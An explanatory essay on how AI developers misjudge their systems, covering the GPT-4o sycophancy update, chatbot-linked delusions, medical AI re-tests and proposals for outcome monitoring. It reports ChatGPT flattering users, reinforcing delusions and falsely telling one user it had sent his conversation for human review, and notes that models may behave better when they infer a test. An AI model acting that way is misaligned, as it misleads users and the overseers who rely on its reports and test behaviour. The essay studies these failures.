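AI developers sometimes misjudge their own systems, but nobody knows how often. Researchers have compared hundreds of therapists' forecasts with the patients' later outcomes. The evidence on AI developers is limited to a few launches that went publicly wrong, a few products that outsiders have re-tested, and some experiments on people who use AI. The best documented of these launches is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model that ran ChatGPT at the time.

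### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trains its chatbots partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, *reward signals* score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests.

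Even a minor signal can change which reply scores higher. Suppose a user describes a poor business plan, and a frank reply scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on expected thumbs-up, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. The frank reply scores higher on the main signal alone. If the main signal counts for 70% of the total and thumbs-up for 30%, the flattering reply scores higher, by 6.9 to 6.8.

Nathan Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, argues that training on several rewards at once tends to favor whichever is easiest to raise. He quotes the AI researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably arises when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer. Users who give thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings are rating answers to their own prompts.

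OpenAI then put the new model through its usual checks. The table lists the main signs available before launch.

| Evidence | What it indicated | Role in the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Question sets on mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good results | Counted in favour |
| Safety tests, mostly for misuse by malicious users | No problem that OpenAI has reported | Could have blocked the launch |
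| A/B test with a small number of users | Users liked the new version | Decided the matter |
| Expert testers' impressions | The model "felt" slightly off | OpenAI considered them and launched anyway |
| Research on mirroring and emotional reliance | Not yet part of the launch checks | None |
| Users' emails to executives in March | Some people felt ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had | None that OpenAI has described |

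The A/B test measured thumbs ratings, preferences between pairs of replies, and usage patterns. The New York Times investigated the launch later that year. Four employees said that one candidate, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its replies and were more likely to return to it daily, according to the version of the article in Khaleej Times, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*.

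OpenAI then had to decide whether to withhold an update with good results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", and it chose to launch. In effect, its rule was that testers' impressions could not stop a release with good numbers. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged sycophancy, and its staff had discussed the risk, but none of the launch tests measured it, so the only evidence about sycophancy came from the testers.

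OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April and watched early use and user feedback over the weekend. By Sunday it was clear something was wrong. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the model's flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI recovered quickly, but a great many people must have used the faulty version, since the company's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. The fault was also easy to see, and The Decoder describes a massive public backlash against absurd flattery. A version that slowly worsened a few users' delusions would not have caused such an outcry, and two days of monitoring would probably have missed it.

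Accounts differ on how clearly the testers had warned the company. OpenAI says the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more worried about changes in tone and style. The Decoder, summarising the New York Times investigation, reports that the team responsible for the model's behaviour found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. OpenAI's post-mortem is unusually frank, but it is a developer's assessment of its own work, and it understates how much the company knew if this report is right.

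OpenAI promised to treat behavioural faults such as sycophancy, deception and making things up as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only an impression and the A/B results were good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, sometimes try new versions on volunteers first, announce even small updates together with their known limitations, and give more weight to "long-term user satisfaction". These changes give the testers' doubts a formal role, but none of them measures how users fare.

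Nathan Lambert regards the launch as an honest mistake. He argues that researchers trust what they can measure, and that when they have hundreds of measurements, they can easily think these cover everything. He adds that staff at leading companies often use special prompts or model versions, so they may not see what ordinary users see. The employees' account of HH suggests that commercial considerations mattered more than he allows. Both could be true, since a company can choose a measure for commercial reasons and then sincerely believe the results.

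The testers were closer to the truth than the numbers in this episode, but that doesn't necessarily contradict Meehl's finding that formulas usually match or beat experts. Burgess checked his tally against which parolees later failed, whereas OpenAI's A/B test was a good measure of which version users preferred, but nobody had checked whether that preference predicted anything about their welfare. One success also doesn't prove that the testers are reliable. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and if the testers had felt uneasy about all five, their unease about this one would have meant little.

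### Warnings from a single user

Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries reported in the New York Times that OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but were not searching conversations for self-harm or distress (passage reprinted in *Chatbot Psychosis*, 2025). Although the company had the records, it did not know how often disturbing conversations were taking place. It has since begun searching for talk of suicide and self-harm, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*.

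Such a search might have found cases like that of Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old with no history of mental illness. During weeks of conversation with ChatGPT, he came to believe that he had discovered a new form of mathematics and that the fate of the world depended on him. Fortune (2025) reports that he broke free of the delusion with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini.

Brooks then asked ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI. Its replies said it had sent it for human review, which ChatGPT had no ability to do. He also wrote to OpenAI's support staff, describing a severe psychological impact and offering full transcripts. After some exchanges with an automated screener, he received instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him. When he protested, he received another generic message, suggesting that he give bad replies a thumbs-down.

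Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, got Brooks's permission to study the transcript, which is more than a million words long. He applied classifiers, programs that label each message for qualities such as excessive agreement. OpenAI had developed and published these classifiers earlier in 2025 as part of research with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that the classifiers labelled more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks as showing "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% as affirming that he was unique.

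These percentages are hard to interpret without a comparison. Adler chose the transcript because the conversation had gone badly, and if the same classifiers labelled 70% of messages in harmless conversations as unwavering agreement, 85% would be a weak sign of trouble. OpenAI had the tools and the conversations to find out, by running the classifiers on a random sample and counting the false alarms. Adler's analysis is therefore stronger evidence that the company neglected an obvious check than that the check would have worked.

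Newer models do better in delusional conversations. Researchers at Stanford University took transcripts of real ones, gave newer models the text up to each user message, and compared their replies with the originals. Every newer model produced fewer delusional, sycophantic and harm-facilitating replies than the transcripts contained, though all still produced some. The comparison may overstate the improvement, because the transcripts came from cases in which a chatbot had behaved badly. It could also understate the improvement, because each model had to continue a conversation full of another model's flattery.

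### Medical AI that outsiders have re-tested

Medicine provides rare cases in which outsiders have checked developers' own performance figures. The best-known example is a program that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Epic Systems, which sells software for patient records, released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

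Researchers usually grade such a program by its *area under the curve* (AUC), the chance that it gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect program 1. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2021, covered 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63, "substantially worse" than Epic had reported. Jercich writes in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the program missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, and that Epic disputed the study.

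In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic had not necessarily miscalculated, because the company and the researchers defined sepsis and its onset differently. Epic had relied on billing codes, which he considered imprecise and of little clinical meaning.

The program's inputs made this worse because they included antibiotics, which doctors order when they already suspect an infection, so the score could rise after the doctor had noticed the problem. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the program identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases overall, in 63% when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and in 53% when they used only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Epic, much like OpenAI, chose the wrong thing to measure,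 and rechecking the calculations would not have revealed the error.

Nurses complained about the program more than a year before the study was published. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* describes how the University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported too many. The first wave of COVID-19, rather than the program's older faults, may have caused the excess alerts.

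Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, and this time hospital data supported the company's own figures. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems. Epic had told the researchers in an online meeting that its internal tests gave AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86. The researchers found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one at the same sites.

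The new version still raises many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. At one site, the analysis left out 30% of sepsis patients because they became ill in the first hour, before a blood count was available. The program cannot make reliable predictions that early. Wong and colleagues did not test whether using the new version saves lives. As of August 2025, Epic reported that more than 100 organisations were still using the original version.

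One product with one bad figure and one good one can't show how accurately developers in general judge their own systems. It does suggest that a developer can improve after outsiders publish measurements, since the second version addressed problems that critics had found in the first.

Recalls provide a cruder check on a much larger number of products. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared for sale. Sixty of them accounted for 182 recalls, 109 of which concerned errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the rate for all devices cleared through the same regulatory route. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical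 validation, and 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies.

Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push public companies to launch too soon. But those companies made almost all of the recalled units, and wide use makes a device's faults more likely to be found.

A later study weakens the case for a link between missing clinical evidence and recalls. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 devices, 43 of them recalled. Of the devices without a clinical study, 7.8% had a recall, compared with 2.6% of those with one. Much of this difference disappeared after they adjusted for other features, such as whether the product included hardware. For a typical device with no earlier safety reports, they estimated a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a clinical study and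 3.7% with one. The plausible ranges, 1.6% to 16.8% and 1.2% to 12.7%, largely overlap.

A recall is also an ambiguous sign of misjudgement. It means that a product the manufacturer thought fit to sell had a fault, but it may also mean that the manufacturer was looking for faults, and a company that doesn't check its devices may never recall one. Patient outcomes could settle the matter, but few studies have measured them, as the title of a 2026 article suggests: *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*.

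### Programmers who thought AI had sped them up

A randomised trial by METR, an AI testing organisation, compared programmers' beliefs about AI with a measured result (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 16 experienced programmers who had worked on large, well-known software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or barred AI on each task.

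The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer).

The developers' predicted and actual times had a correlation of about 0.6, so they knew fairly well which tasks would be long. But they misjudged the effect of AI, which is much harder to see because nobody does the same task twice. Therapists have the same difficulty, since no patient goes through the same months both with and without treatment.

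The trial tested how well users judge speed rather than how well developers judge safety. But Becker and colleagues also asked 54 machine learning specialists, some of them from leading AI companies, to predict the result, and offered them money for accuracy. On average, the specialists expected AI to cut task time by 38%, which was further from the actual result than the programmers' forecast. Thirty-four economists did about as badly, so the specialists' technical knowledge of AI did not make their predictions more accurate.

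The slowdown is out of date. It came from 16 programmers working on projects they knew extremely well, using tools from the first half of 2025. In a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with newer tools, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 18% for ten of the original programmers and by 4% for 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals include a slowdown of up to 9%. METR thinks the true gain is probably larger, because some programmers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants left out tasks they did not want to do without it.

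*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the new data and estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where the programmers had predicted a large benefit. Programmers therefore seem to have some sense of where AI helps, even if the size of the benefit remains hard to judge.

AI companies use such beliefs as evidence. Anthropic has surveyed its own staff to judge how much a model speeds up AI research, which affects how dangerous rapid progress might become. According to METR (2026), which surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April that year, the surveys for two of Anthropic's models had fewer than 20 respondents, and a later one polled 130 people on the company's internal chat.

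Respondents to METR's survey typically reported that AI tripled their speed and made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave lower estimates of value than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

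### How far the comparison with therapists goes

A therapist works alone and relies on memory, whereas a large AI company keeps records of conversations, runs hundreds of checks and has several teams reviewing each model. It should be much harder for everyone in the company to miss a problem. Some people at OpenAI did notice the problem with GPT-4o, but the company didn't act on what they noticed. Similarly, some therapists in Hatfield's counselling records wrote down that a client was worse and planned to carry on as before. But most of the therapists had recorded nothing, and they needed better information. OpenAI also needed a rule requiring it to act on the information it had.

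Companies may also have stronger reasons than therapists to ignore bad outcomes. A therapist who admits that treatment is failing may lose some pride and perhaps a client, while a company that delays a launch may lose customers to a competitor, and the people deciding may own shares. Outcome feedback can correct an honest misjudgement, but it won't do much if a company sees the harm and prefers not to act. The evidence that feedback helps comes from therapists, who have fairly weak reasons to ignore it.

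OpenAI could withdraw a faulty model from all its users in about a day, whereas nobody can correct thousands of therapists that quickly. But a single mistake by the company also reaches all those users at once, while therapists' errors vary from one practice to the next.

Recent models often infer that they may be in a pre-release test, so good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence of good behaviour in use. This problem has no obvious counterpart in therapy.

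The known cases are also a biased sample. The public hears about failures that are dramatic, easy to recognise or the subject of a lawsuit, but not about launches that worried testers and then went fine, or gradual harm that nobody traced to a chatbot. What companies publish has the opposite bias. In a post that Santa Clara University quotes, Adler warned that AI companies tend to favour publishing whatever makes them look good. Combining the two kinds of report would not show how often developers misjudge their systems.

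### Testing developers as Hannan tested therapists

No one appears to have run an AI version of Hannan's contest, in which therapists predicted which clients would end treatment worse off and the researchers then waited for the results. It would need forecasts that nobody could revise afterwards. Before each launch, the testers, the evaluation team and the executives who decide whether to launch would each register a probability that the new version will leave users worse off than the old one. Outsiders with access to the same documents would do the same, and a fixed formula would be used to calculate another probability from the test and A/B results.

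The dispute over Epic's billing codes shows why everyone would have to agree in advance on what counts as worse off. For a chatbot, it might be a rise of a stated size in loneliness scores on a standard questionnaire within 90 days. The company would then run an A/B test in which volunteers in both groups answered the questionnaire at the start and the end.

A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, the average of (forecast − result)², where the result is 1 if the harm occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Suppose that four launches out of 40 turn out to be harmful, and compare three forecasters:

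| Forecaster | Brier score | Harmful launches flagged | Harmless launches flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers 0% | 0.100 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 36 |
| Always answers 10% | 0.090 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 36 |
| Answers 70% for seven launches and 5% for the rest | 0.080 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 36 |

The third forecaster is far more useful than the others, but their scores barely differ because harm is rare, so the organisers would need to publish the numbers of flagged launches as well as the scores.

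Collecting forty launches from one model would also take eight years at GPT-4o's rate of five major updates a year. Several companies could pool their launches, or forecasters could predict a dozen outcomes for each launch. But outcomes from the same launch would tend to go wrong together, so they would provide less evidence than a dozen separate tests.

A harder problem is that if a company withholds a model because its testers expect harm, nobody learns whether the testers were right. Hannan avoided this by keeping the therapists' predictions from affecting treatment. An AI company could do something similar for mild, reversible harms by giving a small group of informed volunteers a version it has doubts about. It could not do so for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, so accurate forecasts about loneliness or bad advice would be weak evidence of how well a company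 judges its most dangerous systems.

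## Which measurements show whether users are helped or harmed?

Any test of a developer's forecasts needs an agreed measure of harm. Possible measures range from how long people use a chatbot to whether they end up in hospital. The table ranks six of them by how directly they measure outcomes, starting with the least direct.

| Signal | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | How much people use the system | Whether they stay because it helps or because they can't stop |
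| Thumbs up or down | Whether a user liked a reply | Harm the user enjoys or hasn't noticed, and everyone who doesn't rate |
| Complaints | Harm that somebody noticed, blamed on the chatbot and reported | People who don't know they have been harmed, or are too ill to write |
| Harmful content in transcripts | What the user and the chatbot wrote | What the user did next, and harm that leaves no alarming text |
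| Questionnaires over time | How people say they are doing | People who stop answering, hide their symptoms or don't realise they are ill |
| Records of illness, work or injury | Events in the person's life | Milder harm, people who never seek help and, usually, whether the person used a chatbot |

A measurement that doesn't record the outcome directly can still be the right one for a particular harm. For example, a transcript can reveal dangerous instructions within minutes, while a hospital record may arrive months later. But the measurements that developers collect most easily depend on users recognising what is good for them. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* warns that waiting for complaints or serious incidents is unlikely to be enough on its own.

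### Users often like the conversations that could harm them

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison of ratings with transcripts. Two of the researchers worked at Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude. The paper defines a person as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values.

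A transcript rarely reveals what somebody's values are, so the researchers mostly measured *disempowerment potential*, meaning that a conversation could lead to one of these results. They looked for three kinds:

- *Reality distortion potential*: for example, the chatbot confirms a user's belief that the government is plotting against them.
- *Value judgement distortion potential*: the user lets the chatbot decide what is right or whether a partner is a bad person.
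- *Action distortion potential*: the user hands over personal decisions, such as what to write in a break-up message.

The sample was 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe". The researchers say the method gives a broad picture, not precise rates.

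Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential of the other two kinds was rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. About one conversation in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in an acute crisis. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those about health, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

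Some transcripts contained signs that the harm had already happened. In 0.048% of conversations, the user seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% the user had acted against their own values, often by sending a message the chatbot had drafted and then regretting it. Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably a minimum, since people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

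These rates don't show how many people are affected. If severe reality distortion potential were spread evenly across users, about a third of people who had ten conversations a week would encounter it within a year (1 − 0.99924⁵²⁰ ≈ 0.33). It is probably concentrated in far fewer people who encounter it repeatedly, but the study can't confirm this because it examined each conversation in isolation.

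The researchers also took a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were also above average when the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. They were well below average when the user had acted or judged against their own values, probably because such cases were often identified partly by the user's expression of regret. Users therefore seem to rate conversations lower once they notice harm, but those who have just come to believe in a conspiracy feel that the chatbot has helped.

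People who rate conversations are not typical users, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a franker reply. The result still matters for training, because developers use human ratings to build *preference models*, programs that score possible replies while a chatbot is learning. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. When they chose the highest-scoring of up to 32 replies, the share of disempowering replies hardly changed, so the preference model did not correct the problem on these prompts, though raw thumbs ratings might have made it worse.

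### What trials of chatbot users have found

A randomised trial can show how similar people respond to different replies. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. All three chatbots ran on the same version of GPT-4o with different instructions.

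People who used the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood by it, found the conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards than people who used the neutral one. But they were less satisfied with their interactions with other people (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The two groups did not differ in general mood or in how much time they spent with others. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one.

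A developer who relied on users' reactions to each conversation would therefore have picked the version that left people slightly less happy with their friends and family. The effect was only 0.2 standard deviations, satisfaction was an exploratory measure, and the researchers had chosen topics on which flattery was likely to do damage. Ibrahim and colleagues also based this finding on a comparison of two chatbots, so it concerns the effect of flattery rather than the effect of using a chatbot.

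The best-known trial is harder to interpret. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended topics. Questionnaires measured loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and "problematic use", meaning compulsive use with harmful effects. The researchers registered their research questions in advance and paid each participant $100, according to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025).

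In a randomised trial, participants who spent more time with ChatGPT ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less, even after the researchers adjusted for their scores at the start. This much-quoted result is a correlation, because the researchers did not assign how much time participants spent with the chatbot. People who were having a bad month may have talked to it more.

The March 2025 version of the paper also reported that people using either voice were less lonely than text users who used ChatGPT for the same amount of time. But comparing people with equal use partly undoes the random assignment, because the voices changed how much people used ChatGPT. The engaging voice group averaged 6.2 minutes a day, and the text group 4.4. A more recent paper, *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026), summarises the trial as finding no significant effect of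 the assigned conditions. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it could not test whether using ChatGPT makes people more or less lonely.

Evidence of benefit is no stronger. Sharma and colleagues cite two other randomised trials of sustained chatbot use, and neither found a discernible long-term benefit to well-being.

### What health records add

Studies that follow paid volunteers for three or four weeks reveal little about severe mental illness, so some researchers have turned to psychiatric records. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a Danish study that searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". For 38 patients, chatbot use seemed to have made their illness worse, most often by strengthening delusions. Another 32 seemed to have used chatbots constructively, for example to understand their symptoms.

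Dividing 38 by 54,000 would not give the rate of harm, because staff had not routinely asked patients about chatbots and only 126 patients had notes that mentioned them. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the research, thinks the cases are "only the tip of the iceberg". He may be right, since the therapists in Hatfield's study often failed to record that a client was worse. But some of the 38 might have deteriorated without a chatbot, and the researchers say they have not shown cause and effect.

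*Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* searched records at Vanderbilt University Medical Center from December 2022 to April 2026 and found 73 patients with psychosis whose notes mentioned AI in a relevant way. Raters classed 28 as having "AI psychosis", in most cases because a chatbot had reinforced ideas the patient already had. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no documented conversations with a chatbot. Counting every relevant mention of AI alongside psychosis would have given 73 cases instead of 28.

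Of the 28 patients with AI psychosis, 17 were in their first psychotic episode. Monitoring only people with a known diagnosis would probably have missed many of them. Most cases in the study came after GPT-4o was released in May 2024. This is weak evidence against that model, because the period after its release was longer than the period before and many more people were using chatbots by then.

Health records come close to measuring outcomes directly but contain little information about who used a chatbot, for how long or what it told them. South London and Maudsley, an English mental health service, plans to study how often its anonymised records mention chatbots and which patients use them. In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026) propose asking patients to donate their transcripts and linking these, with consent, to hospital admissions, changes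 in medication and self-harm. Nobody appears to have linked chatbot use to records of employment or injury.

### Following one person over weeks

In psychotherapy, the most useful alarm compares a patient's progress with that of earlier patients who started at the same severity. Chatbot users could also be compared with an expected course, but most are not in treatment, so there is no reason to expect them to improve. Their scores should stay roughly level, except that those who start unusually high or low should drift towards the average.

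The OpenAI and MIT trial supplies enough numbers for a rough example. Average loneliness at the start was 2.22 on a scale from 1 to 4, with a standard deviation of 0.77, and each extra point at the start went with about 0.88 of a point at the end. If the average stays the same:

Expected final score = 2.22 + 0.88 × (first score − 2.22)

If the correlation between first and last scores is also roughly 0.88, about one user in ten should finish more than 0.47 points above this expectation (1.28 × 0.77 × √(1 − 0.88²) ≈ 0.47). An alarm could use 0.47 points as its limit. The table applies this limit to two invented users.

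| | First score | Expected after four weeks | Alarm above | Actual score | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.3 | Not on track |
| Tom | 3.5 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 3.5 | None |

A single survey in week four would pick out Tom, who is very lonely but no lonelier than when he started. Mia would look ordinary because her score is close to the average. Only her earlier score shows that she has become much lonelier than similar users.

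Checking Mia's conversations reply by reply might reveal nothing either. Morrin and colleagues point out that people can deteriorate without any overtly unsafe text, for instance by losing sleep or withdrawing from others. Two people can also write much the same thing in very different states of mind. Morrin and colleagues want researchers to ask users how certain they feel and whether they would consider evidence against their beliefs, and to find out how they slept that night.

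Safety tests have become longer, but they mostly measure the chatbot's replies. Newer tests typically last about five turns, while harmful conversations can run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks. OpenAI has published a 40-turn test of replies about suicide and self-harm. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 did worse as the conversation lengthened, while the October version stayed steadier. The test can help find faults in a model, but a developer would still need to know what was happening to the user.

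It is hard to decide how large a change should trigger an alarm. Steenstra and Bickmore (2025), in *A Risk Taxonomy for Evaluating AI-Powered Psychotherapy Agents*, suggest comparing each user of an AI therapist with that user's own baseline on factors such as hopelessness, and treating a shift of more than one point on a ten-point scale as a possible risk. They acknowledge that thresholds based on data have yet to be set. Psychologists they interviewed said therapy may require people to feel worse for a while, so an alarm should depend on how long a change lasts as well as its size.

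Comparing each user's scores with those expected from other users can miss harm that affects everyone. If a chatbot made all its users slightly lonelier, the expected loneliness scores would also rise, and the system would flag no more people than before. Detecting this harm requires a comparison with people who did not use the chatbot or who used a different version.

### Did the chatbot cause it?

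Comparing users with non-users is not enough to show whether a chatbot helps or harms people, because distressed people may be more likely to use one. Suppose that 200 people in a town of 1,000 are seriously distressed, and that a companion chatbot has no effect on anyone. If 30% of the distressed people and 10% of the others use it, 60 of its 140 users, or 43%, will be distressed, compared with 16% of non-users. The chatbot would appear to more than double the rate of distress, even though it had no effect.

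Much of the published research also leaves cause and effect unclear. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, which covers 119 articles, reports that dependent use of chatbots correlates with mental health symptoms, but either could lead to the other.

Following people for longer helps only partly. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and followed up with 439 of them after an average of 12 months. People who used it intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, and those who did had lower well-being and spent less time with other people.

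The link through continued use was tiny, with each extra standard deviation of early chatbot use associated with well-being about 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later. Zhang and colleagues measured continued use, time with other people and final well-being in the same survey, so they can't show which changed first. A person whose life had gone badly might have withdrawn from friends and only then turned to the chatbot. The later well-being of the 63% who did not answer the second survey is also unknown.

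Selection can also make a chatbot look good. Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues (2026), in *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*, tracked changes in psychological functioning among users of Ash, a mental health chatbot, during their first four weeks of use. Many of them, like therapy patients, would probably have improved over those weeks anyway. The researchers call their findings preliminary.

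A *randomised rollout* would deal with selection. A developer that was about to introduce, say, a memory of past conversations could:

1. recruit users who agree to answer questionnaires, before anyone knows who will get the new feature
2. give it to a randomly chosen half and hold back the rest as a control group
3. ask everyone the same questions at the same times, including people who stop using the chatbot
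4. compare the two groups as assigned, however much each person used the feature.

The last step avoids the difficulty with heavy use in the OpenAI and MIT trial. Suppose 12% of the people offered the feature deteriorate, compared with 10% of the control group. Chance aside, the offer caused the two-percentage-point difference, because the groups were otherwise alike. If only 40% of those offered the feature used it, and the offer had no effect on the rest, the feature raised deterioration among its users by five percentage points (2 ÷ 0.4).

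Keeping a small control group on the old version for several months could reveal slower effects. It would not show how chatbots in general affect people, because the control group would still have the old version and might also use a competitor's product. Measuring that would require people who agree to go without chatbots for a while, and they might differ from people who would refuse.

A developer that suspects a version harms people can't ethically give it to them just to measure the harm. Companies usually run A/B tests without asking each user, but a trial that asks about depression or suicidal thoughts needs informed consent and someone to respond when an answer suggests danger. That response may help the participant and so hide part of the harm the trial is meant to measure.

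Withholding a safeguard is also hard to justify if the developer is confident that it works. Random assignment is easiest to defend when nobody knows which version is better, or when some users would have to wait anyway because the safeguard can't reach everyone at once. The trial would need a rule for stopping early if one group began to do badly.

Excluding people with psychosis or suicidal thoughts from a trial would protect them, but the trial would then provide the least information about the users chatbots could harm most. Morrin and colleagues suggest that consenting patients could take part in supervised experiments that vary how sycophantic a chatbot is or how it ends a conversation. For example, chatbots often stop abruptly when suicide comes up, and nobody has shown that this is safer than continuing the conversation.

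### What symptom scores leave out

Questionnaires may not capture what people mean by getting worse. For *Deterioration in mental health*, Låver, McAleavey and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 patients at outpatient clinics in western Norway. The patients talked more about their lives as a whole than about their symptoms or treatment. They described being constantly on guard against the next setback, which exhausted them even when they were stable. Several hid their difficulties from others or themselves.

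For some patients, getting worse meant feeling invigorated or euphoric while spending irresponsibly and damaging their relationships. A depression questionnaire might record this as an improvement. Låver and colleagues also cite research in which patients with poor scores had become more aware of their problems, so a worse score may have been a sign of progress.

The interviews are a good reason to ask about sleep, work and relationships as well as symptoms, and to ask people whose scores trigger an alarm what has changed before deciding that they are worse. But fifteen interviews are too few to show how often scores are misleading, and an imperfect questionnaire may still be far better than an impression, since Hannan's therapists foresaw only one of 40 deteriorations.

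The objection is strongest for delusions. A user who believes that a chatbot has revealed their divine mission may report excellent well-being, just as users who had adopted false beliefs gave Claude good ratings. A questionnaire filled in by the user is unlikely to detect the delusion reliably, but a relative, a doctor or a health record might.

### Gaming the measure

Goodhart's law, which says that people tend to game any measure that becomes a target, applies to outcome measures as well as tests. A company could send its questionnaire just after a pleasant conversation, count only the people who were still using the chatbot, or discourage troubled people from signing up. It could also train the chatbot to produce better scores, which might teach it to cheer people up shortly before they answer.

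The results could depend heavily on when users are asked. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, the sycophantic chatbot did better on questions asked straight after each conversation but worse on users' satisfaction with other people over the three weeks. A company could therefore get either result by choosing when to ask.

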